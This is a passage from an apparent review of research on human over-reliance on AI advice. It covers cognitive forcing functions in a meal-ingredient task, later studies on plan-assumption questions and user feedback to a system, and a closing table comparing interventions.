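- answer first, then see the suggestion and decide whether to change their answer; or
- wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

In the comparison designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. One of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, but this made no significant difference. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

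| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. On meals the AI got wrong, people using them still did worse than people who had no AI. On meals the AI got right, the figures in the table imply that people were right about 72% of the time when its advice appeared immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing functions, so thinking first seems to have made them miss some right answers.

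On these rough figures, forcing functions raise accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lower it by 5 when it is right, so they would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using them only in the small share of cases where they are likely to help, taking the AI's uncertainty into account. If the AI was right in half of its uncertain cases and the effects were the same, forcing functions would raise accuracy in those cases by 7 points.

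Participants rated the system as more complex when it used forcing functions (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not find the task more difficult. Their average ratings of trust and liking were slightly lower, but the differences were not significant.

The benefits and drawbacks of forcing functions also varied with need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. With forcing functions, people with a high need for cognition followed 57% of the AI's wrong suggestions, down from 77%. They also trusted and liked the system significantly less. The others followed 37%, down from 50%, but neither this drop nor the changes in their trust and liking were statistically significant.

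Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between people with a high need for cognition and those with a low one. The evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct ingredient choices rose from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. When the substitute also had to be correct, only the high group improved significantly. The researchers analysed the groups separately and did not report a direct test of whether the benefit differed between them.

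Many experiments use the same two-step, answer-first design to measure reliance. If answering first makes people more careful, those experiments may underestimate how often people follow wrong advice in ordinary use, where the advice usually appears immediately.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which three forcing functions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They worked especially poorly for people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, cites research suggesting that forcing functions can worsen automation bias.

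*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a different approach. In the experiment, 214 people completed writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. A fourth group went straight to the draft.

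Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not add to mental load. Combining the two exercises did not work better and may have worked worse. Users found the question about changing a step more helpful, so, as in the meal experiment, they preferred a design that was not the best at protecting them from the AI's mistakes.

The question about assumptions may have worked because it gave people something specific to check against the writing task. A ship's officer could similarly ask which vessels a recommended turn takes into account. Asking this would be quicker and safer than waiting 30 seconds for the recommendation while another ship approaches.

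### When people correct the system

Operators can also give feedback to an aid, for example by correcting its mistakes so that it can learn. This could raise trust by giving operators some control. Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Yin and colleagues, found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's predictions if they could adjust them slightly. But correcting an aid's mistakes also draws attention to them.

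Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, ran three experiments on the effect of giving feedback. In the first, 107 people reviewed images in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. The researchers told participants in half the conditions that the system would learn from their feedback, but the system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

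People who corrected the boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse. Feedback had no significant effect on trust in this experiment and only a borderline effect on perceived accuracy (*p* = 0.050), although the paper's abstract states that it lowered both. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. Two of the four groups came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not assign everyone at random at the same time.

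The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject label, and some also changed the list of words the system treated as most relevant. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. People in every group came to think the system was improving, although its accuracy was again constant.

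Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing relevant words feels like teaching the system one's own way of thinking, whereas correcting a box around a face only highlights an obvious mistake. That is possible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including whether they used text or images. The participants did not make decisions with the system's advice in any of the experiments, so the results do not show how giving feedback affects reliance.

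### Effects on right and wrong advice

Few of these experiments measured both under-reliance and over-reliance, as the gaps in the table show.

| Intervention | Effect on following right advice | Effect on following wrong advice | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a high overall accuracy | Not measured separately; more switching overall | Not measured separately; more switching overall | Can raise trust above what the aid deserves |
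| Stating the false-alarm rate | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | No better detection; the rate is easy to misread |
| Showing predictive values | More reliance on silence when silence was usually right | Not measured separately | Little benefit when people can learn from feedback |
| Showing probabilities instead of explanations | Lower (76% against 84%) | More recovery from wrong answers (38% against 16%) | Some right answers lost; no significant gain in accuracy |
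| Letting people see an early failure | Not measured separately | Fewer people misled (2 of 44 against 9 of 44) | More checking |
| Having people debug the AI | No improvement in appropriate reliance | No improvement in appropriate reliance | Training time |
| Forcing functions in the meal task | Probably slightly lower | Lower (48% against 64%) | System seems more complex; some people like it less |
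| Asking about a plan's assumptions | Not reported | Lower | Users found another question more helpful |
| Letting people correct the system | Not measured | Not measured | Can make the system seem to be getting worse |
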